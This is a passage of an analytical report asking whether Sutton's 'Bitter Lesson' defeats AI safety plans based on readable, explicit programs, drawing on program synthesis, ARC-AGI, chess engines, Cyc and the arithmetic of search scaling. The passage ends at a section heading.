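# The bitter lesson as an objection to making AI safe through explicit programs

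## The safety proposal and the objection to it

The most capable AI systems today are large neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. People don't write the weights themselves and can't read them as a list of rules. Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building it from explicit programs instead, which people could read, check and change. The main objection comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton claimed that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods with built-in human knowledge in the long run. If he is right, and if explicit programs count as built-in human knowledge, neural networks will eventually outperform them, and a safety plan that depends on explicit programs will fail.

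An explicit program-based system is an AI system that holds its knowledge or decision rules as code or logic that people can inspect, and not only as network weights. Many designs also include a neural network.

### One rule in two forms

Suppose a motor moves a greenhouse window, and the gardener wants the window open when the air is hot or humid, unless it is raining. As a program, the rule takes three lines:

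```
if raining:            close
else if hot or humid:  open
else:                  close
```

A very small neural network can encode the same rule in four numbers. Each condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The network multiplies "hot" by 1.37, "humid" by 2.05 and "raining" by −4.11, adds the results and subtracts 0.92. If the total is above zero, the window opens. On a hot, dry day the total is 0.45, so the window opens. If it starts to rain, the total drops to −3.66 and the window closes. The network gives the same result as the program in all eight combinations of these conditions, as would countless other sets of four numbers.

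Supporters claim three benefits for safety, and the window example illustrates each of them. First, people can read the program. A gardener who has never written code could spot a mistake in it. Somebody could find the rule in the four numbers only by trying all eight combinations of conditions, and with a hundred conditions there would be about 10^30 combinations. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) places the practical value in debugging, because people can study the faulty program to see what went wrong when the system makes an error. The paper only conjectures that this would improve safety.

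People can also prove things about a program. This one never opens the window in the rain, because its first line settles every rainy case before the other lines apply. The network is small enough to allow the same proof, since rain brings the total down to −1.61 even when it is both hot and humid. Larger networks are harder to verify than larger programs can be. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri's survey of methods that combine code with networks, explains that automatic proof methods tend to be efficient only on programs that are small or that break into parts that can be checked one at a time. Neural networks are neither, and verification has reached only fairly small ones. The survey also describes a way to get a proof when one part of the system is a network. The program follows a short, readable rule while a stated condition holds and hands over to the network otherwise.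 The checker tries to prove that the whole program is safe whatever the network outputs, so a successful proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

The remaining benefit is that people can change one part without retraining the rest. Suppose the gardener decides that heat should open the window even in the rain, but humidity should not. The program needs one new line at the top ("if hot: open"), and anyone can see what it affects. In the network, raising the number for heat from 1.37 to anything above 5.03 works. The more obvious change, weakening the number for rain, cannot work, because that number would have to be above −0.45 for heat to open the window in the rain and below −1.13 for humidity not to. In a network with billions of weights, people rarely know which ones to change, so they usually train it further and then test whether any other behavior changed.

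Real cases are less tidy than the greenhouse example. Chaudhuri gives a program that a learning system named NEAR found for recognising when laboratory mice in a video are sniffing each other. In plain words, the program classifies the mice as sniffing if they are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy is 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural network, which is a small loss of accuracy for a rule that a biologist can argue with. But the actual code also contains nine fitted numbers that this summary leaves out, so part of what the program has learned is in something rather like weights rather than in its structure.

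### Programs that a machine finds

Nobody could write down by hand everything an advanced AI would need to know, so researchers are interested in program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that meets a given specification. The specification states what the program must do, and is often just a set of examples, each with an input and the right output. The synthesiser writes candidate programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose basic operations, called primitives, suit one kind of problem. It composes primitives into longer programs and checks them against the specification. A greenhouse DSL might have primitives for reading the sensors and moving the motor, together with "if", "and" and "or". Given a table of the eight weather combinations and the right window position for each, a synthesiser could try compositions until one reproduced the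 whole table.

The usual alternative is an end-to-end neural network, which is trained to go from input to output with no explicit program in between. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) compares the two approaches. In machine learning, the model is a smooth function with many parameters, and it learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This takes a lot of data. In program synthesis, the model is a graph of operations from a DSL, and learning is a search through possible combinations of them. Very few examples can be enough, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 50 operations, there are about 300 million chains of five steps and about 10^17 chains of ten.

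Addition shows the benefit of using a program. A system can store sums as separate facts and estimate the ones in between, or it can store the procedure for adding. The procedure gives the exact answer even for numbers far from any the system has encountered, and Knoop and Chollet regard this kind of generalisation as the reason to want programs. Their argument is about capability, but it favours the same systems as the safety argument, which is one reason the two are so often made together.

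### ARC-AGI puzzles

Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks by the AI researcher François Chollet in which a solver must infer each task's rule from very little experience.

Versions 1 and 2, from 2019 and 2025, are static. Each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids, then a new input for which the solver must produce the output. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells in ten colours, and every task is unique. In an invented example, each input might contain several grey shapes, and each output the same shapes with the largest one in red. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average version 1 task and about 300 for one from version 2. Such puzzles suit program synthesis well because the example pairs serve as a specification, and a DSL with the primitives "find the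 shapes", "pick the largest" and "recolour" can express the rule in the example above in one line.

Version 3, from March 2026, is interactive. The solver faces something like a small video game on a grid of 64×64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and lets the solver discover the basic mechanics, and later levels require it to combine what it learned in earlier ones. Scoring compares the number of actions the solver takes with the number humans take, and reasoning between actions does not count. The solver starts without a specification. It gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to act, watch what changes, and work out both how the game behaves and what counts as winning.

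AI systems caught up on version 3 within the year. In March, the foundation reported scores below 1%. In September, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December, though only with a special test set-up that used an adapter from the provider.

### Who has hoped for readable AI

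Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, complained in 2022 about AI made of billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, has since asked what readable alternative he could have had in mind. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn read Yudkowsky and others as calling for a more interpretable kind of machine learning, and replied that a better alternative probably does not exist. Thane Ruthenis, in *Research Agenda* (2025), proposed to build a world-model, a body of knowledge about how the world works, in a symbolic language that people could study as they would a vast codebase. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of their safety. Nicky Case and Nora Danger also hope for readable AI and have worked on their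 own system.

These proposals differ a lot. Ruthenis, for example, wants a machine whose finished product is symbolic, not one that learns by symbolic methods. But a critic can make the same argument against all of them.

### The argument

1. Historical premise: systems with built-in human knowledge have repeatedly lost to search and learning that scale with computation.
2. Classification premise: explicit program-based systems belong to the losing kind.
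3. Competition premise: a safety strategy built on a weaker method fails, because others will use the stronger one.
4. Conclusion: the attempt to make AI safe by building it from explicit programs will fail.

The historical and classification premises together imply that systems based on explicit programs will fall behind. This forecast is inductive, so it also assumes that the past pattern will continue. The competition premise turns the forecast about performance into an objection to the safety strategy. A critic can accept all three benefits, that programs are easier to read, verify and edit, and still conclude that the systems that matter will not be built from them.

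The classification premise initially looks like the weak one, because program synthesis is a form of search, and search is one of the two general methods that Sutton recommends, along with learning. Knoop, in his half of the talk with Chollet, tells the history of AI much as Sutton does: researchers built in their own expert insight for decades, then computing became cheap, and general search and learning took over. Both speakers then recommend program search as part of the way forward, so they evidently do not count it among the methods that were replaced. The critic can answer that the search runs inside a domain-specific language that somebody had to write.

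### The dilemma

That answer leads to a dilemma that makes the objection hard to escape. Something has to supply the primitives, the ways of combining them and a way to decide which programs to try first.

If people supply this structure, the system is readable, because its programs are written in terms that people chose. But then it improves only as fast as people think of better terms. ARC-AGI is a small example. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search over a library of hand-crafted primitives, and the ARC Prize Foundation describes that style as dominant for the next three years. In 2024, test-time training, in which a neural network keeps learning from the examples in each new puzzle, scored 53.5%. This is only one benchmark, and the hand-built approach had also improved. Knoop and Chollet put refined versions of it at 36%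 that year and thought brute force alone could feasibly reach at least 50%. Still, learning overtook the hand-built approach, as the critic would have predicted.

If a general search supplies the structure, more computation may keep producing better structure, but nothing restricts the search to ideas that people share. In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth starts from the most attractive case, a short and elegant algorithm for intelligence with careful comments in the code. Wyeth thinks such an algorithm may well exist, but expects it to learn and modify itself until "it looks like noise". One reason is that knowledge compressed as far as possible has no regularities left that would help a reader. Wyeth also cites Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Wyeth presents all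 this as speculation with some mathematics behind it, and the compression argument applies to a limit that a useful system might never approach.

DreamCoder, a system described in Chaudhuri's survey, fits neither side of the dilemma well. It began with a few general primitives, such as "add" and "do this to every item in a list", and worked on data simulated from physics equations. As it solved problems, it built a library of its own procedures, including vector addition and the dot product, which any physicist would recognise. So a search produced structure that people could read. But the equations already came from human physics, and it is much less clear what a far larger search would produce in a subject that people understand poorly.

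The next part covers the historical premise through Sutton's essay and its cases. The four parts after that cover the classification premise: how search over programs works and what more computation achieves, which choices people still make in it, what changes when language models guide the search, and what happens when these models write an environment's rules as code. The report then considers the other side of the dilemma, whether programs found by machine would stay readable, and after that the competition premise.

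## Sutton's essay and its historical cases

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay of less than two pages about 70 years of AI research, Sutton argues that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. He says this always helps in the short term and is personally satisfying to the researcher, but in the long run it leads to a plateau and can even hold back further progress. In his account, the breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

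Sutton attributes the lesson to the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make expert knowledge one of the few ways to get better results. Suppose that such knowledge is worth as much as ten times the computing power, and that the price of computation halves every two years. In just under seven years, a rival without the knowledge can buy ten times the computing power for the same money. That is longer than most research projects but much shorter than a career.

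Cheaper computation alone can't explain why a program with built-in knowledge loses, though, because that program can run on the cheaper machines too. It falls behind only if it makes worse use of them. Sutton thinks it usually does, because time spent adding knowledge is time not spent on scaling, people become attached to one approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He concedes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", so his claim is about what tends to happen in practice.

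Sutton therefore advises researchers to build in only methods of discovery. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, even apparently simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry, so a system should discover them itself. The two methods he thinks can scale without limit are search and learning. He does not claim that neural networks must win, and in two of his four cases, chess and speech, the first method to beat the hand-built systems was not a neural network.

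### Chess and Go

A traditional chess program has two main parts. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The evaluation function scores each position where the search stops, for example by counting the pieces and checking how exposed each king is. Sutton's first case is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he credits the win to massive, deep search. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that the machine's 480 special chips examined an average of 126 million positions per second in the longer searches of that match.

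But Deep Blue's evaluation function contained a great deal of human knowledge, in the form of over 8,000 features. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen describes one in some rough notes on Sutton's essay. A rook is worth more on a column with no pawns in its way. If the pawn in the way could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue still gave the rook about half the bonus it would get on an open column. The team considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

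Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Campbell and colleagues then judged the search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function, adding features to fix problems from the 1996 games. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that the team had emphasised speed at first. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he described the later philosophy as "Chip speed is secondary" and planned to include every evaluation term from the chess books. The team also more than doubled the number of chips between the matches, so nobody can tell from the result how much each change contributed. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, which seems fairer than Sutton's description.

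Later programs dropped the hand-written knowledge. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, started from the rules alone and learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses that the same approach, run on the computers of 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He also complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" leaves open whether to expect such a change in five years or a hundred.

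Stockfish, a free chess engine, moved from a hand-written evaluation function to a neural network between 2020 and 2024. The hand-written version was still strong in the summer of 2020, when it won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship against Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, with 23 wins to 16 and 61 draws. That August, the Stockfish developers added a small neural network that could score positions instead. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the gain was around 100 Elo points, which means an expected score of about 64% against the old version. For a while, Stockfish used the network only when the two sides had fairly equal material. The developers removed the hand-written function altogether in release 16.1, in 2024.

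Stockfish's developers kept the explicit search. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, can search over 500 million positions per second. The developers also still choose the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs for pieces under threat. Stockfish 19, released in September, added inputs for pairs of pawns, which made it stronger, and dropped some of the threat inputs as redundant.

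With this combination of search and network, Stockfish has won all eleven seasons of the championship since August 2020, most recently by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It beat Leela in nine of those finals. But Stockfish also relies heavily on Leela, because its developers train its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network.

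The result is only partly readable. People can still follow the search code, but the knowledge of what makes a position good, which a chess player could once have looked up in the source code, is now in the weights.

Go researchers spent decades on programs that used human understanding of the game to reduce the need for search. Sutton judged that all that effort proved irrelevant or worse once others got search to work on a large scale. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016, still learned partly from human games. AlphaZero learned without them and was stronger, but people still supplied the rules, the search procedure and the network design. The rules help more than they might seem to, because a computer can use them to generate as many games as needed, each with an undisputed winner.

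### Speech and vision

In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, of the vocal tract and of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities, estimated from recordings. In Sutton's account the statistical systems won, and over the following decades statistics came to dominate all of language processing. Rogers (2026) quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek as saying that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist.

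Some of the linguists' ideas remained in the method that won in the 1970s. Nottingham explains in *the bitter lesson six years on* that engineers still converted the sound into hand-designed features before giving it to the model, and that each hidden state stood for part of a phoneme. It took more than 40 years to replace these hand-built parts. In wav2vec 2.0, from 2020, a neural network learned its own representation of speech instead.

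Computer vision followed a similar course. For years researchers designed features by hand, such as SIFT, a method for describing a small patch of an image so that a computer can recognise it at another size or angle. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet instead learned its features from a huge set of labelled photographs. In a major competition, its top five guesses missed the right label for only 15.3% of images. Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, put its lead over previous models at more than ten percentage points. Efros (2023), in *Engineering AI vs. Science AI*, estimated informally that the deep learning revolution had made 80% of the papers from before 2013 obsolete.

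AlexNet also had human knowledge built in. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, because its designers knew that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a photograph. An enormous amount of data could replace this built-in knowledge. The Vision Transformer of 2020 largely gave up the assumption, instead cutting the image into patches and letting each patch draw on every other. In Nottingham's account, it reached the best results of its time once it had trained on more than 300 million images.

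How people represent the world may also affect how much data a system needs. Brown IVL (2026), a computer vision lab that accepts the bitter lesson for its own field, observes that models of three-dimensional data need far fewer examples. Some use under a million objects, and one for CT scans used 150,000. The lab says researchers still need to quantify the effect.

### Cyc

Sutton's essay omits Cyc, which may be the most ambitious attempt to build human knowledge into AI. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common sense as explicit facts and rules. Because people could read and correct each entry, Cyc is closer to what some safety researchers hope for than any example in the essay. It grew to about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

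Lenat expected Cyc to eventually contain enough knowledge to learn by itself, by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments, but it never reached that point. The company behind Cyc found customers, but its known commercial products used standard methods that larger firms also offered.

Lenat had started Cyc because he was disappointed with an earlier program, his Automated Mathematician. Written in 1976, it searched for interesting mathematical concepts, which it represented as small programs. It began with 115 concepts and about 250 hand-written rules of thumb, discovered the prime numbers, and then stopped finding anything interesting. When Lenat added more rules, it made a few more discoveries and stopped again. Lenat concluded that a machine needed far more knowledge to start from, whereas Sutton would presumably have concluded that it needed a way to acquire knowledge by itself.

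Cyc is good evidence for the third part of Sutton's claim, that hand-written knowledge can reach a plateau. It is weaker evidence for the fourth part, that an opposing approach then wins, because Cyc never competed on public benchmarks. Cyc failed when measured against its founder's own forecasts, but it was a single, secretive project led by one man with firm opinions, so some of the failure may have had causes other than its reliance on hand-written knowledge.

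### Where the human work went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that search and learning still needed human ingenuity, which had moved to designing the network, choosing the training regime and labelling the examples. One of his examples is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. Engineers could program a stage that corrects for the lighting, so that the network can rely on colour, or they could collect and label images until the network learns to do this itself. Brooks counted both as building in knowledge. He wanted researchers to consider the total cost of a system, including its electricity, and warned that chips were no longer improving at the old rate.

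Brooks was right that the work had moved to designing networks, but this work fits Sutton's argument better than the old work did. Unlike a colour-correction stage, which helps only with colour, a better network design can help with many tasks and gains from more computation. Later research also weakened another of Brooks's examples. He thought it "pedantic to the extreme" to make a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in an image, but the Vision Transformer learned much of this a year later. He also worried more about the computation required than the AI companies have, and they have gone on to train far larger networks.

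Still, given his argument, critics of explicit programs have to explain why a general-purpose programming language should count as built-in human knowledge if the design of a neural network doesn't.

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, had also replied by 25 April 2019, according to den Hengst (2019). A TWIML interview with Welling from the same year, *Gauge Equivariant CNNs, Generative Models, and the Future of AI*, covered the relative importance of models, data and compute. Sutton's essay is mostly about the trade-off between models and compute, and hardly discusses where the data comes from.

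The growing supply of data may explain a good part of why built-in knowledge helps less at scale. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who thinks most methods that stop helping at scale were "extra training data in disguise". On this view, built-in knowledge gives a system information it could also have learned from enough examples, so the advantage shrinks as examples accumulate and should last where they stay scarce. Nielsen reports that the physicist Kyle Cranmer finds some problems in particle physics close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but manageable once researchers build in the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more in fields where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

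### Which cases count

Sutton's four cases also have unusually clear objectives. A program wins or loses the game, and it gets the word or label right or wrong. In 2019, *A Turing Award for deep learning*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, highlighted a point from the debate about the essay that the measure of success matches the goal in vision and speech, but a goal like "solving intelligence" is too vague to have such a measure. Search and learning both need something to optimise, so they have an advantage where a good score exists.

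Another problem is that Sutton picked the cases himself. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. He adds that better algorithms from human mathematicians have brought far more progress in factoring large numbers than faster hardware has. People also still use symbolic programs every day. SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true, help engineers check chip designs. Compilers translate source code into machine instructions, and proof checkers test every step of a mathematical proof.

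A defender of Sutton could reply that these are not AI problems. Nielsen rejects this as winning by definition, since "AI" would then just mean the problems that are hard for symbolic methods. A better reply is that people can specify exactly what a compiler has to do, and one that translated 99% of instructions correctly would be useless. Recognizing a cat in a picture is different because nobody can specify exactly what makes it a picture of a cat, and 99% accuracy would be excellent.

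SAT solvers partly support Sutton's argument. They are search programs that benefit from faster machines, but their developers have also added many techniques designed by hand.

Explicit programs are still used for exact tasks, but learned systems have replaced them in tasks that require judgement. Chess involves both, and Stockfish still handles the rules with explicit code but uses a neural network to judge positions. An advanced AI would need to do both kinds of work, and Sutton's cases cover the kind at which symbolic methods have always been weakest, so they are hard to dismiss as a biased sample.

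### An attempt to measure the lesson

To get beyond hand-picked examples, Yousefi and Collins sampled 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Three language models scored each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, including how far the method relied on learning rather than human engineering and how well it would scale with computation. The average scores on those two questions rose over the period, most sharply between 2015 and 2020.

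They also compared each paper's total score with its citations. In 2015 the score explained 17% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), and each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations. The link was much weaker in most other years, and the score explained essentially none of the variation in 2010 and 2011 and almost none in 2021.

This is weaker evidence for the lesson than it looks. Yousefi and Collins measured what researchers wrote about and cited, not which methods worked better, so the trend mostly shows that deep learning became popular. Their instructions to the models also listed deep learning as an example of what should score highly. They acknowledge that they had no human ratings to check the scores against, and that abstracts from one conference may not represent the field.

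Their results for search also fit poorly with Sutton's argument. Scores for relying on search rather than rules of thumb did not rise in the same way. From 2016 to 2021, papers with higher search scores got fewer citations than papers that scored similarly on the other four questions.

### Sutton on language models

Critics of explicit programs often point to large language models as the latest proof of the lesson, but Sutton is not so sure. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still thought that search and learning had "just totally won". Researchers used to call these "weak methods" because they contained no expert knowledge. But he called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the lesson, since they use massive computation and also put in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience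 to overtake language models, which would add them to his list of methods that were overtaken.

Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice people have always become locked into it. Patel also mentioned models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training with rewards. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to standard planning, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world from what happens in it. Language models have kept improving since then, and part of their training now rewards them for solving problems instead of imitating text, so they have become harder to place on either side of Sutton's distinction.

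Anna Rogers goes further than Sutton in a 2026 post for ICLR Blogposts, *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. A chess program can generate its own games, but people have to write the text that a language model learns from. Rogers concludes that scaling has made these systems more dependent on human knowledge. In her view, training on text from another model doesn't remove that dependence, because that model learned from people too.

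If Rogers is right, the handicap was the need for experts to enter human knowledge by hand, not the knowledge itself. Cyc's assertions cost almost $7 each, whereas language models could draw on text that people had already written for other reasons.

Patel also asked whether hand-crafting might make sense again once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, since there could then be millions of them and their number would grow with computing power. Sutton saw no reason to bring in expertise from other agents, because AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge. But he also described the lesson as an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

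Patel's question bears directly on the historical premise. Hand-built systems could improve only as fast as people could work on them, and human labor does not get exponentially cheaper. If machines can write and revise the explicit code, that limit disappears. Sutton's other reason, that built-in knowledge makes a method harder to scale, might still apply.

### A tendency with conditions

The historical cases show a tendency with exceptions. Hand-written knowledge has usually lost where success was easy to score, data was plentiful, and people could not say precisely what they knew. Explicit programs are still the standard where people could say it precisely, as with compilers, and built-in knowledge still helps where data is scarce, as in parts of physics. The timing has varied too much to help with forecasting. Stockfish's developers switched to learned evaluation 23 years after Deep Blue's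 win, and hand-chosen inputs were still making the engine stronger in 2026.

The premise is strong enough to discourage a plan to write down an advanced AI's knowledge by hand, and Cyc makes it stronger. It is much less informative about programs that a machine finds for itself, because none of the losing methods in Sutton's essay worked that way. The nearest precedent is the Automated Mathematician, which searched over programs and eventually stopped producing new ideas, but it had a few hundred hand-written rules and ran on a 1970s computer.

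## How search over programs works and what more computation buys

Program synthesis is a form of search, which Sutton recommends. Whether this exempts explicit program-based systems from the classification premise depends on how the search works and how much it improves with more computation.

### Generate and check

The simplest synthesiser lists programs from shortest to longest, runs each one on the examples and stops at the first that gets them all right. *An Introduction to Herb.jl* (Hinnerichs, Gardos Reid and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for program synthesis, gives a small example. The specification is four pairs of numbers: 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 5 and 3 becomes 7. The language contains the numbers 1 and 2, the input x, addition and multiplication.

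The only three programs with no operations are 1, 2 and x, and none of them fits the examples. There are 18 programs with one operation, such as 1 + x and 2 × 2, and none of those fits either. There are 216 with two operations, and ten of them fit, including (2 × x) + 1 and the equivalent x + (1 + x), which the library's search returned. A search by size therefore needs to try at most 237 programs here. But there are 3,240 programs with three operations and 54,432 with four.

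The order matters because several different programs can fit the same examples. If the specification had only the first two pairs, (2 × x) + 1 would fit, but so would (x × x) + (x + 1), which turns 2 into 7. A search that starts with short programs finds (2 × x) + 1 first. The shorter program is usually the better choice, because a program too short to store the examples one by one must have captured some pattern in them.

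Checking one candidate program usually takes very little time, but finding one that passes takes a lot of computation, as *Narcissus* (2026) stresses. Most research on program synthesis is therefore about how to avoid trying every program.

### Top-down, bottom-up and random search

Top-down search starts with an empty program and fills one gap at a time, so it mostly handles unfinished programs such as (x + ?) + ?. It can sometimes reject a program before filling every gap. Every output in the example above is odd, but 2 × ? is even whatever goes in the gap, so the search can drop it and every program that completes it.

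Bottom-up search starts with the smallest complete programs and combines them into larger ones. Because each piece is complete, the search can run it, and when several pieces give the same outputs on the examples, it needs to keep only one. The 18 programs with one operation include 1 + x and x + 1, which always give the same output, and 2 × 1, which is equivalent to the smaller program 2. Only six of the 18 compute something new. Building the next size from those six takes 72 combinations instead of 216, and the saving grows at larger sizes because each discarded piece would have gone into many larger programs.

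Random search tries only some of the possible programs. Its best-known form is genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza did much to develop. It starts with a population of random programs and scores each one. It then copies the better ones into the next generation, changing random parts of some copies and swapping parts between others. After many generations the population may contain a good program, but this isn't guaranteed.

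*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that met at least one of eight criteria for matching human work. One run rediscovered a layout for electronic filters that George Campbell had patented in 1917. Some of the criteria were easier to meet, and the list also includes a simulated football program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones.

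Koza thought that the results had grown more intricate largely in step with computing power, and predicted that both would keep growing. An earlier overview, *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence*, matched a series of increasingly substantial results to five roughly tenfold increases in computer time. This looks like an example of Sutton's lesson, but the five increases multiply to a factor of about 100,000, which is a lot of computation for five advances.

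### Levin's universal search

All these searches use a language that somebody chose for the problem. In the early 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin found a search over every program a computer can run. It works on any problem where a proposed solution is quick to check.

The search divides its time among the programs rather than running them one after another, because some never finish. Every extra bit of length halves a program's share. One way to do this is in rounds, each twice as long as the one before. In each round, every program short enough to get a share runs for that long. If some program ℓ bits long solves the problem in T steps, the search finds a solution after roughly 2^ℓ × T steps.

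For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about a billion steps, which a modern computer can do in about a second. A 100-bit program is only as long as about 12 characters of ordinary text, but with the same running time, the search takes about 10^33 steps. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need 40 million years.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that the factor 2^ℓ depends on the length of the best specialised solver, not on the problem being solved. In theory, one general search is therefore as good as every specialised method, apart from a constant factor, though they add that this factor can be "astronomically large".

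Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, suggests that a general search over programs could be practical. Human brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so Levin thinks brains must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. But each bit the programming language wastes doubles the search time, so a practical version would need an extremely concise language. Levin suspects that brains have one, but calls this "just a feeling". Levin leaves open whether there is a general search algorithm that nobody could speed up tenfold, even on a hand-picked infinite set of problems.

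The example of Fermat's theorem supports Levin less than it seems to. Mathematicians build on centuries of earlier results, so the part they have to guess is much shorter than the whole proof. Ray Solomonoff, another founder of this theory, noticed in the 1980s that a search could also reuse parts of earlier solutions, so that a new solution takes fewer bits to write down.

In Achille and Soatto's idealised setting, each bit of information that past data share with the solution can at best halve the search time. At best, ten such bits save as much time as a computer about a thousand times faster, and twenty save as much as one about a million times faster. So learning from earlier problems can reduce the exponent in the search time, whereas extra computing power only multiplies the number of steps the search can take.

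### What a thousandfold more computation buys

A search in a DSL faces the same exponential growth. Suppose the language offers 20 choices at each step, giving 20^n programs of n steps. A search that can try 1.28 billion candidates can cover all 20^7 programs of seven steps. A thousand times as much computation adds only about 2.3 steps.

If guidance narrows the search to three choices at each step, the search can reach about 19 steps on the original budget. A thousandfold increase in that budget adds about 6.3 more.

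| Effective choices per step | Steps reached with 1.28 billion candidates | Steps added by 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 6.3 |

Guidance that cuts the choices at each step from 20 to 3 lets the search go about 12 steps further with the same computing power. Without the guidance, the search would need 20^12 times as much computing power, or about 4 × 10^15, to go that far. The guidance also makes each later increase in computing power add almost three times as many steps.

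Knoop estimates that the price of computation has fallen a hundredfold every decade since 1940. At that rate, a fixed budget pays for a search one step deeper about every six and a half years if each step has 20 choices, and about every two and a half years if each step has 3.

The calculation overstates the benefit of guidance because it assumes that the right choice is always among the three that remain. If the guide keeps the right choice 95% of the time at each step, it will do so at all 19 steps only about 38% of the time. A safer design uses the guide to decide which programs to try first and never rules any out. A bad guess then slows the search, but the search can still find the solution.

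In *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-Based Search* (2022), Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues used a small neural network to estimate from the examples how likely each choice was, then tried programs in order from most to least probable. Within 100 seconds and a million programs per task, their method solved 97 of 137 tasks on lists of numbers. It generated about 39,000 programs per second. A rival method generated almost twice as many per second but solved only four tasks, because most of its programs were irrelevant.

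The same experiments show that program search can easily use extra hardware. Fijalkow and colleagues divided the space of programs so that no two processors would try the same one. With six processors instead of two, their random-sampling method produced 2.8 times as many programs, close to the ideal of 3. Their main method gained even more, partly because each processor had a simpler region to search.

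A search that runs many times faster doesn't reach much further. In *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (2026), synthesis ran 7.6 times as fast on a graphics processor as on ordinary processors, and a better way of finding programs to prune made it another 5.0 times as fast. In the 20-choice example, the combined speedup of 38 times would let the search go only 1.2 steps further.

Rules that exclude redundant programs can do better than this. Such a rule might forbid multiplying by 1, or allow only one of 1 + x and x + 1. In *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025), rules like these slowed the search when there were few programs, because applying them takes time. As the number of programs grew, the rules helped more and more in all four languages tested. This growing advantage suggests that the rules reduce the effective number of choices at each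 step, which is the number that matters in the table.

### Why a near miss may not help

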